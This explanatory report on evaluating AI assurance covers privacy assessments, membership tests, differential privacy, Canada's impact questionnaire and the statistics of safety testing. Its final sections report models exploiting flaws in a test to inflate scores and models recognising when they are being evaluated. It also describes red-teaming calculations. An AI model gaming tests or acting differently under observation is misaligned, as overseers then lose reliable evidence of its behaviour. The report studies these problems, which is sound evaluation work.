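A company that claims its AI system protects people's privacy may be relying on a document, a test or a mathematical proof. The document is a privacy impact assessment, in which the company describes the personal data it uses, the risks to people and its precautions. The test is usually a membership test, which measures how well someone can tell from a model whether a particular record was in its training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The proof shows that the system satisfies differential privacy, a limit on how much one person's data can affect what the system produces.

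| Tool | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy impact assessment | The organisation has considered the risks and recorded its precautions | Whether the precautions work |
| Membership test | One method of testing found little | Whether a better method would find more, and whether a few people are badly exposed |
| Differential privacy | No method can exceed the stated limit, if the software is correct | Whether the limit is low enough to matter |

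### Privacy impact assessments

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the assessment must cover what the organisation will do with the data, whether this is necessary and proportionate, the risks, and the measures against them. If a high risk would remain after those measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The organisation judges the remaining risk itself, so if it underestimates that risk, it can also avoid the outside check.

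An evaluator can mark every testable statement in a privacy assessment. They can check "We delete applications after six months" against the database. "The model does not retain personal data" is a prediction about the model, and a membership inference test might contradict it. Other parts, such as whether the organisation should have collected the data at all, need judgement that no metric can replace.

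The form itself may also be out of date. Kaye and Dixon argue that some privacy rules only a decade old no longer fit advanced AI systems well, and that nobody yet knows what would work better.

Organisations may reuse parts of this assessment in the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment, so finding the same assurance in both documents does not mean that two teams checked it.

### How an average hides the people at risk

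Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 10,000 patients. An evaluator runs a membership test on those patients and on 10,000 people whose records the hospital did not use. The test labels 101 people as members with high confidence, and 100 of them are. Its results for the other 19,899 are guesses, and half are correct, so its overall accuracy is about 50.2%.

Anyone who ran the test could identify 100 patients with 99% certainty, but a report that gave only the accuracy would make the model look safe, because the accuracy is close to the 50% that a coin flip would score. A more useful measure is the share of members the test identifies while mislabeling very few outsiders as members. Here it identifies 1% of members and mislabels 0.01% of outsiders. With guessing, the two rates would be equal.

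Even this measure is an average over everyone in the data. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, examined image-recognition models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With false accusations held to 0.1%, a membership test identified 4% of the training images. They then used 20,000 models to measure the rate for each image, and found that it was 99.9% for the most exposed one. The most exposed images were unusual, such as a boat on land or a person mislabelled "truck".

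They also describe an absurd "defence" that announces whether one particular person is in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. It passes the usual evaluations, and its score improves as the evaluator adds more people, even though that person has no privacy.

Aerni and colleagues then retested five real defences, adapting the test to each where necessary and planting records that resembled the most exposed ones. The share of planted records that the test identified was between two and more than 50 times the share of ordinary records. One defence, which trains the final model only on synthetic images, had looked among the most private on average, but the test identified 72.2% of its planted records, the second-worst result. The tests all used one set of photographs, so the percentages may be quite different for medical or financial records, but anyone evaluating defences for those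 records would still need to look for the worst case.

### Membership tests on language models

Some tests of language models have had the opposite fault and appeared to detect leaks when they had not. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular benchmark that treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after 2023 as text the model had not been trained on. Other researchers had shown that a simple program could identify 94.7% of the older articles, with a false positive rate of 5%, from differences in wording between the two groups and without using a language model. A good score on this benchmark was therefore not a valid measure of what a model leaked.

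Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They took a model partway through its training and compared text it had already processed with text that came later in the same shuffled collection. None of six published tests did significantly better than guessing on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

A vendor could cite such a result as proof that language models don't leak, but a stronger test can succeed where these fail. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models for comparison, some with and some without each text. Their test clearly beat guessing on most of the models they attacked. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it.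 Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. When one model was trained twice on half the text instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the last part of the original training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and inserted one document, chosen by a coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. As the reference, they used the developer's own version of the model, which was trained on the same data without those documents. An outsider would not normally have such a closely matched reference.

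For documents the model had seen once, the AUC was 0.767, but with false accusations held to 1%, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Setting a separate threshold for each type of text raised that share to 16.5%, and a refined score raised it to 31.4%. A report should therefore state how the tester set the threshold.

With a detection rate of only 3.8%, a positive result can also be poor evidence that a document was in the training data. If 100 of 10,000 documents had been in the training data, the test would find about four of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so about 96% of the flagged documents would be false positives.

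The test identified most of the inserted papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. Collections are easier to detect than single documents. With a close reference model, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if no single article by a journalist can be identified, it may still be possible to detect that a developer used the journalist's whole archive.

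Later training does not reliably remove the traces either. After Banaei and colleagues trained the model to follow instructions, 89% of the average effect remained. These figures may not apply to leading commercial models, which are far larger. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a position paper, calls for replacing the usual metrics with broader benchmarks.

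### What epsilon means

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise to a calculation, such as a count or a step in a model's training. The strength of the guarantee depends mainly on a number called epsilon (ε). Let *D* be a dataset and *D*′ the same dataset with one person's data changed. For every set of possible results *S*, a differentially private procedure *A* satisfies

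P[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Leaving aside δ (delta), a very small allowance for failure, this means one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. Seeing a result can therefore change someone's odds that the person's record is in the data by at most the same factor. The last column below shows how certain someone who started at 50% could become that the record is there.

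| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

At epsilon 1, differential privacy keeps an attacker who suspects that a person's record is in the data from becoming nearly certain of it, but at epsilon 8 the guarantee allows near certainty. Aerni and colleagues mention that some real deployments use values around 50, where the limit on how many times the attacker's odds can multiply is a 22-digit number. A company that advertises "differential privacy" without giving epsilon therefore hasn't said how much protection it offers.

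The buyer also needs to know what epsilon covers. If epsilon is 1 for each record and a customer has five records, epsilon for that customer can be as high as 5, a factor of 148. Repeated releases also add up, so ten releases from the same data at epsilon 1 each can bring the total to 10, a factor of about 22,000.

Epsilon is only an upper limit on leakage, so a high value does not prove that a system leaks. In the experiments by Aerni and colleagues, a model trained with a little noise had an epsilon above 100 million, which is too high to be a meaningful guarantee. Yet the other defences with similar accuracy exposed at least 5.5 times as large a share of the planted records as this model did. A company may have good reason to train this way, but its evidence of privacy then comes from the membership test, and it should not present the formal proof as evidence of protection.

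Even a low epsilon limits only what people can learn from the results. It does not stop a thief from copying the original database or show that the company collected the data lawfully.

### Similarity scores for synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones, so that a hospital, for example, can share realistic patient data without sharing its patients' records. Vendors often check privacy by measuring how close the synthetic records are to the real ones used for training. The data pass if the synthetic records are no closer to the training records than a second set of real records, held back from training, is.

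Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, reviewed 12 vendors. Almost all claimed to comply with privacy laws, and five did not offer differential privacy. They also give an example of how badly the check can fail. If a vendor published the held-back records themselves and called them synthetic, the two sets of distances would be identical, so the data would pass every test even though the vendor had published half of the real records.

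Some of the tests measure only the distance below which the closest 5% of records fall. A set of 1,000 synthetic records could therefore pass even if 40 were almost identical to real people's records, as long as the others were far enough away. Unusual people are again the most likely to be exposed.

Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered 78% to 100% of the unusual training records from synthetic data that had passed the privacy tests. They assumed that an outsider could repeatedly generate data and see its privacy scores, as some vendors allow. Much of the information leaked through the scores, which the software calculated from the real records without adding noise. Differential privacy in the generator did not prevent this. The percentages do not apply to an ordinary release, because a customer who receives one fixed dataset and no scores could not carry out the same attack.

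Similarity metrics can also raise false alarms. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that a close match to a real person's record may not matter if nobody could identify that person anyway, and recommends against using similarity metrics on their own to report privacy. Ganev (2024), in *Synthetic Data, Similarity-based Privacy Metrics, and Regulatory (Non-)Compliance*, argues that these metrics cannot establish legal compliance, and notes that official data releases in the United States, the UK and Israel have used differential privacy.

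### Testing for bias with sensitive data

An employer must know or estimate applicants' ethnicity to calculate an impact ratio for ethnic groups, but privacy law discourages it from collecting that information. The GDPR gives special protection to data about ethnic origin, health and religion, among other things, but not to data about sex or age. A European company may therefore find it much easier to test for bias against women than against disabled people or ethnic minorities.

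The EU widened an exception for bias testing in July 2026. The new Article 4a of the AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. It extends the permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, if the bias could cause serious harms such as unlawful discrimination. One example in the preamble is software that scores applications for public permits. The article does not require these additional groups to test for bias.

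Anyone relying on the exception has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends.
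- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The EU's data protection bodies had urged in January that such testing still be allowed only where strictly necessary and within close limits, according to National Law Review. A separate law may loosen other rules by making more personal data available for training AI. The member states agreed a negotiating position on it in October 2026 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

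Two of the conditions make it harder to check a bias test. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could keep out an independent auditor, and it is unclear from the article whether an auditor under contract counts as another party. The company could run the auditor's code on its own computers and hand over only the totals, but the auditor would then need another way to confirm that the company used the right data. The requirement to delete the data means that nobody can repeat the test later. The company should therefore keep the counts for each group, the code and a description of the data, none of which needs to identify anyone if the groups are large enough.

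Differential privacy can protect those counts. At epsilon 1, the standard method changes a count by about one person on average. The hypothetical lender approved 560 of 1,000 people in group A and 380 of 1,000 in group B, so moving each count by one person leaves its impact ratio at 0.68. But the employer selected only six of 10 men and four of 10 women, so the same change could turn its ratio of 0.67 into 1.0 or 0.43. Combining several months of applications would reduce this distortion, but the employer would have to keep the sensitive records for longer.

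## Testing questionnaires and risk scores

A questionnaire turns someone's description of an AI system into a score or a risk level, so a mistake in the description can make the result wrong. Evaluators who know the scoring rules can test a questionnaire without access to the system. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a good one to examine because its scoring rules are public.

### How Canada's assessment produces a risk level

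The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department has taken to reduce the risks. The Government of Canada weights the questions and publishes the maximum for each area:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
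| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a raw impact score. If the department has at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
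|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The software | No special approval |
| 2: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The software | No special approval |
| 3: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | The department's top official |
| 4: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The safeguards in this table come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text of the directive. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, so a department should check the details against the latest text. In the 2023 version, a department could also satisfy the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

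### A project at the threshold

Suppose a project has 93 of the 169 risk points (55%) and 61 of the 77 mitigation points (79%). It gets no deduction, so it is at level 3. With one more mitigation point, it would have 80.5% and qualify for the deduction. Its risk score would then fall from 93 to about 79 (47%), putting it at level 2.

Under the 2023 rules, that one point would remove the requirements for the top official's approval and for a human to make the final decision. The mitigation points come from measures such as consultations, audit trails and privacy protections. These are worthwhile, but none of them replaces a person who can refuse to follow the software.

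A department gets the deduction only if it scores at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, and the deduction doesn't grow with further points. A department with 61 points therefore gets the same level as one with none, if they have the same raw score. The deduction changes the level only for raw scores of roughly 26% to 29%, 51% to 59%, or 76% to 88%.

### What the weights assume

*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that Treasury Board Secretariat staff set the points for a question by judging its importance relative to the others. Using personal data, for example, adds points. Such judgements are unavoidable, but an evaluator can check whether they give sensible results in extreme cases.

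| Invented project | Points | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for impact and decision, zero for everything else | 60 (36%) | 2: moderate |
| Zero for impact and decision, maximum for everything else | 109 (64%) | 3: high |
| Zero for data, maximum for everything else | 114 (67%) | 3: high |

The first project has the worst possible answers about its effects on people but gets a lower level than the second, which has no points for those effects. No project can reach level 4 without some points for data. Real projects are unlikely to be this extreme, because a system that can seriously harm people will usually have points in other areas too. But these cases show the weakness of adding all the points together, since a low score in one area can offset a very high one in another. The government could fix this with a rule that certain answers about impact put a project at level 3 or above, whatever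 its total.

### Answers that nobody has to check

The department that wants to automate a decision also fills in the questionnaire. A high level means spending more time and money, and at level 3 the department can't leave the final decision to the software, even though that may have been the purpose of the project. The staff therefore have an interest in a low score.

Staff can get a lower level without lying. The project with 93 risk points and 61 mitigation points would also fall to level 2 if they chose an answer worth one point less on nine of the 65 risk questions.

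Vague questions make this easier. For example, departments have to describe how they ensure that data are representative and unbiased, and two honest people could disagree about whether an annual spot check is enough. During the third review of the directive, people whom the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted asked for more user-friendly questions, better assessments and stronger oversight. They also wanted the government to examine whether the existing requirements worked.

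Not knowing an answer can also lower the score. Under the government's instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should select the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. A department that never asked its vendor whether the model keeps learning after launch could get fewer points than one that asked and found out that it does. An evaluator should ask which risk questions the department couldn't answer and recalculate the level using the highest-scoring option for each.

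Departments have to provide documentary evidence only if someone requests it. They also don't have to work with the federal team that maintains the tool. Benoit Deshaies, the team's director, told Kaye that assessments tend to be more robust when they do. IT departments often ran the early assessments, and Deshaies suggested that technical staff with no background in law or social impacts may be ill-equipped to do them.

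The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance before a system goes live. This would make a particular person answerable for the assessment, but the department would still be confirming its own compliance.

### Systems missing from the list

A system that nobody reports gets no risk score. In 2023 New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance in New York City's agencies. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out his recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

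The follow-up audit found that the city relies on agencies to report their own AI tools and carries out some risk assessments only on a "consultative or voluntary basis". The city has no complete inventory of the tools and no formal process for public concerns. A city spokesperson replied that the annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. The increase could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or using more AI.

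By law, the city must also set up an office to evaluate these tools and handle complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but when Route Fifty published its article, the city had announced little beyond a budget for six positions.

An auditor can estimate how many tools are missing from the agencies' list by comparing it with a second source, such as purchase records. Suppose agencies report 120 tools and the purchase records contain 50, of which 30 are on the agencies' list. The list then seems to cover about 60% of all tools, which suggests a total of about 200. This estimate assumes that agencies report purchased tools as often as other tools. If they forget free software that staff sign up for themselves more often than purchased tools, the real total is higher.

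### Faults that appear only in use

Kaye's 2025 comparison of Canada, Chile and Singapore found that some faults appear only when a tool is in use. Kaye suggested looking more closely at how people interpret a tool's metrics and at their interests and motivations. A Chilean case in Kaye's *When Purchasing AI* (2024) shows how faults can emerge in use.

SUSESO, Chile's social security and medical insurance agency, handles last-resort appeals over paid medical leave, most of them from people with lower incomes. Its staff of about 80 had received around 200,000 claims in a year. In 2023 the agency hired vendors for two projects, a model to speed up decisions on medical leave and an audit of an older model for work-related mental health claims. At the time, it had to choose vendors using the standard bidding terms from ChileCompra, the procurement agency.

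The terms covered accuracy, explainability and bias, but they gave more weight to price and competition. Rodrigo Moya, who managed both projects, called the terms "rigid" and would have preferred them to give more weight to a vendor's ability to protect data, reduce bias and make a model transparent.

A vendor with a poor fairness score can still win a contract by offering a low price. Suppose, for example, that price counts for 50% of a bid's score and fairness for 10%, and two vendors are equal on everything else. Vendor A scores 100 for price and 40 for fairness, which adds 54 points to its total. Vendor B scores 85 for price and 100 for fairness, which adds 52.5, so Vendor A wins. A buyer can prevent this by setting a minimum fairness score that every bidder must reach.

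The terms also gave no guidance on how staff and software should share decisions. Moya worried that advocates of full automation could use a good fairness result to support their case. Anyone reading the terms beforehand could have seen the weight given to price, but its effect depended on which vendors bid. The question of who should decide became pressing only when the agency was about to have a model that could replace its staff.

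Many potential vendors, even large ones, were also unfamiliar with the ethical requirements, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025), so the Chilean team had to write guides and provide training.

GobLab, a university laboratory, helped SUSESO evaluate both models. One of the metrics was the disparate impact ratio, a measure derived from the US hiring guideline and used here outside its intended purpose.

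Moya still thought the terms had done some good. They forced vendors to analyse the effects of their systems, helped convince SUSESO's finance staff that bias and transparency mattered, and gave Moya a reason to spend time on ethical questions despite tight deadlines. ChileCompra revoked the terms in December 2023 to adapt them to a new procurement law, and published optional guidance in the meantime.

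### Compliance checkers built on language models

Some newer tools use a language model to compare a system's documentation with the law. Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *PASTA*, present one for developers who have no legal training. It works in four steps:

1. The developer describes the system on a detailed model card. This took the 12 people in a user study 28 minutes on average.
2. The software divides each law into short passages and skips comparisons that are unlikely to matter.
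3. A language model scores how relevant each remaining passage is and how far the system, as described, seems to violate it.
4. The developer gets a colour-coded chart of the problems and suggestions for fixing them.

Checking a system against five laws takes less than two minutes and costs about $3. Some commercial governance platforms, which do much more, cost over $100,000 a year.

The researchers validated PASTA by comparing its scores with the consensus of human experts. The rank correlation was 0.76 for relevance and 0.63 for violations, where 1 means PASTA and the experts put every item in the same order and around 0 means their orders were unrelated. Between 87% and 94% of PASTA's scores were within one point of the experts'.

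Scoring within one point of an expert can be easy. On a five-point scale, a program that always answered 3 would be within one point of every expert score except 1 and 5. The correlations show that PASTA does better than that, but the weaker correlation is for violations, which matter most to a buyer. A buyer should also ask what share of expert-identified violations the software missed.

Even perfect agreement with the experts would not show that the system complies, because PASTA works from the developer's own description. If a developer falsely claims that it tested the model for bias, the claim could mislead both PASTA and experts who read the same card. Participants in the user study were confident that they could identify risks from the reports, but their confidence does not show that the reports were right.

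The law can also change after someone builds the checker. PASTA's five laws included Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the state has since replaced, and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that Parliament never passed. A compliance report should therefore give the date of each legal text it uses.

A buyer can test any such checker by planting faults in the description it assesses. For example, the buyer could take the description of a sound system, delete the sentence about human review and see whether the software flags the omission. The buyer could then replace that sentence with a vague one, such as "staff oversee the system where appropriate", which should not earn full credit. This test is especially useful for commercial platforms because, as Yang and colleagues point out, their vendors typically keep the workings confidential.

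### What questionnaires do well

Questionnaires are cheap, and people can use them before there is a system to test. A Canadian department first completes the assessment at the start of design, when it cannot yet calculate an impact ratio or run a membership test but can still change or abandon the plan at little cost.

Canada's questionnaire also produces a public record. Kaye reports that the immigration department's published assessments are the main public source of information on its automated systems. One assessment covered a system that sorted applications for an international youth work programme. William Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the assessment process, was surprised to find a detailed analysis of effects by gender and age published with it. The document helped lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the department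 categorised applicants.

Another published example concerns a machine-learning model for managing the workload of Canada's employment insurance programme. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the model a raw score of 30 and places it at level 1, so the directive did not require peer review. But outsiders can read the department's answers and judge whether 30 is too low.

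Written answers also help official investigators. Under the 2023 directive, the government keeps the right to test a vendor's software for an audit or investigation, and to let outside experts do so. If a department has stated that its system does not use age, the experts can check that specific claim.

### How to test a questionnaire

The simplest test of reliability is to have two people complete the questionnaire separately from the same project files. One should come from the project team and the other from outside it. Suppose they assess 40 projects:

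| | Outsider: level 1 | Outsider: level 2 | Outsider: level 3 | Outsider: level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team member: level 1** | 17 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Team member: level 2** | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| **Team member: level 3** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Team member: level 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

They agree on 28 of the 40 projects, or 70%. Since most projects are at the lower levels, they would agree on about 36% even if each kept the same number of projects at each level but chose which ones at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is (0.70 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The direction of the disagreements is more worrying, because the team member chose the lower level in 10 of the 12 cases. If each were equally likely to be lower, the team member would be lower in 10 or more cases only about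 2% of the time. The evaluator should then find the questions on which their answers differed most often, and rewrite those questions or require evidence for the answers.

An evaluator can also change one answer at a time and recalculate the level. The project with 93 risk points and 62 mitigation points would return to level 3 if it gained seven or eight risk points, depending on how the tool rounds a score of 50.3%. It would also return to level 3 if it lost one mitigation point. When a level depends on one answer, someone outside the department should check that answer, or the department should adopt the safeguards of the higher level.

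Comparing risk scores with later incidents tests their validity, but it takes years and the results can mislead. If the scores are valid, high-scoring systems should cause more serious problems than low-scoring ones. But high-scoring systems also have more safeguards, which may prevent problems, and more people watching them, who may notice more problems. The comparison also needs a reliable record of complaints, successful appeals and withdrawn systems. New York City, for example, has no formal process for collecting public concerns.

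Canada's questionnaire is also difficult to evaluate because agencies had published only 22 assessments by August 2024. The questionnaire has changed since an earlier version, which had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so evaluators can't directly compare old scores with new ones.

With so few cases, it makes more sense to study individual failures, starting with those in which a system at level 1 or 2 caused serious harm. An evaluator can use the published answers to find out whether the department gave a wrong answer, the weights were too low, or the questionnaire did not cover that kind of harm.

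## Judging safety tests of general-purpose AI models

When evaluators test a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, they observe the model itself instead of relying on someone's description of it. But such a model can do far more than any test covers, so evaluators have to infer how it will behave elsewhere from how it behaved in the test.

### From a score to a safety claim

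Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can break into computer networks, gets a low score and concludes that the model is safe to release. The conclusion depends on a chain of five links:

| Link | In this example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The model attacks simulated networks | Real networks have weaknesses that the simulated ones lack |
| Scoring | Software counts a success when the model retrieves a hidden file | The model finds the file through a shortcut |
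| Effort to draw out ability | Testers give the model tools, time and several attempts | A real attacker would give it more |
| Threshold | The developer treats success on 20% of tasks as dangerous | Nobody can show that 15% is harmless |
| Conclusion | "Safe to release" | The model is dangerous in a way the test did not cover |

The way a test is scored can greatly change its result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Results also depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts failures in three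 ways, and only the broadest includes nonsense, which one of the models tested produced 6.1% of the time.

Testing effort matters especially for dangerous abilities, because weak testing produces low scores, which reassure people. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, let models process 100 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 10 million in a simulated cyberattack, their performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even the higher score was only a lower limit on what the models could do.

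Evaluators who agree on how dangerous a model is can still disagree about whether it has crossed a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

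### What 445 benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well benchmarks are designed. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445.

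Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. People disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" includes. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

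Without a test of statistical significance, a reader can mistake random variation for progress. If one model answers 82% of 500 questions safely and another answers 80% safely, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, assuming their errors are independent, so the two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Reused questions cause other problems. Mathematics exams that ban calculators, for instance, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model handles harder numbers. The questions may also have been in the model's training data. When researchers wrote new questions like those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, models scored significantly lower on them. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical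 reasoning.

Only 8.1% of the benchmarks in the review concerned alignment, or whether a model behaves as people intend. The review covers academic papers, so it leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, which may be better or worse. Its percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because when two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52).

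### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers give a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the testers can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 failures.

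After *n* clean trials, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The second and third rows match the sizes of real tests examined in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). (This is not the Kaur who studied how data scientists read SHAP charts.) The largest of the eight tests it examined had 2,100 questions. If a model failed once in 10,000 requests, a test of that size would still find no failures 81% of the time.

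A clean result is good evidence about common failures. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A run of 520 trials with no failures is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5%. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, so it hardly helps distinguish them. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless and wants developers to state which failure rates their tests could rule out.

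These calculations assume independent trials. If the 300 requests are 30 requests, each in 10 wordings, the model may respond to all 10 wordings alike. There would then be only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit would be about 10%. With a weaker correlation of 0.1 between wordings, the 300 requests would be equivalent to roughly 160 independent ones, and the limit would be about 1.9%.

Testers should also ask each question more than once, because a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% even with the randomness setting at its minimum. Estimates from a few repetitions were much lower. But repeated answers are not independent trials, and a report has to make clear whether it is counting prompts or answers. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's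 report on Claude 2, an older model. The company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported problems in four cases, so a reader can't work out what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful.

The most important assumption is that the trials resemble real use. If they don't, even a million trials without a failure set no limit on the failure rate in practice. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, and the benchmarks might be more like the requests of real attackers. AISI studied how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI and found that people's questions were far more varied than machine-written ones. Some people avoided asking directly, particularly in dating conversations.

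A test can miss failures even if its questions are realistic, because the public will ask many more questions than the testers did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to reduce this problem. Testers measure how likely each question is to produce a bad answer, even when the probability is very small, and use the pattern to forecast the worst cases when many more questions are asked.

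Red teaming needs a different calculation, since an expert who tries 100 attacks, each based on the last, has run one trial, not 100. The calculation depends on how often the whole campaign succeeds against unsafe models and against acceptable ones. Suppose it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model that had a 50% chance of being unsafe, that chance falls to 10%. If it instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, the chance falls only to 40%. Testers can estimate the first rate by attacking a model that they know has the fault, much as a bank can plant a fault to test an explanation tool. Kaur reports that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often the attacks on them succeed.

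### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better if it can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of the three main developers did better than its predecessors.

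This experiment measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that they act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models differed by more than 1% in how often they complied with requests when they seemed to be observed and when they didn't. The research organisation Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores could block its release. According to OpenAI, in 52% of samples the model's reasoning showed signs that it recognised an alignment test, but it still answered almost every question correctly.

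Models can also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, gave Claude models the same tasks from users with 280 different identities: 70 well-known AI figures, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The models predicted their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated whether they could solve hard problems, graded answers and handled borderline requests.

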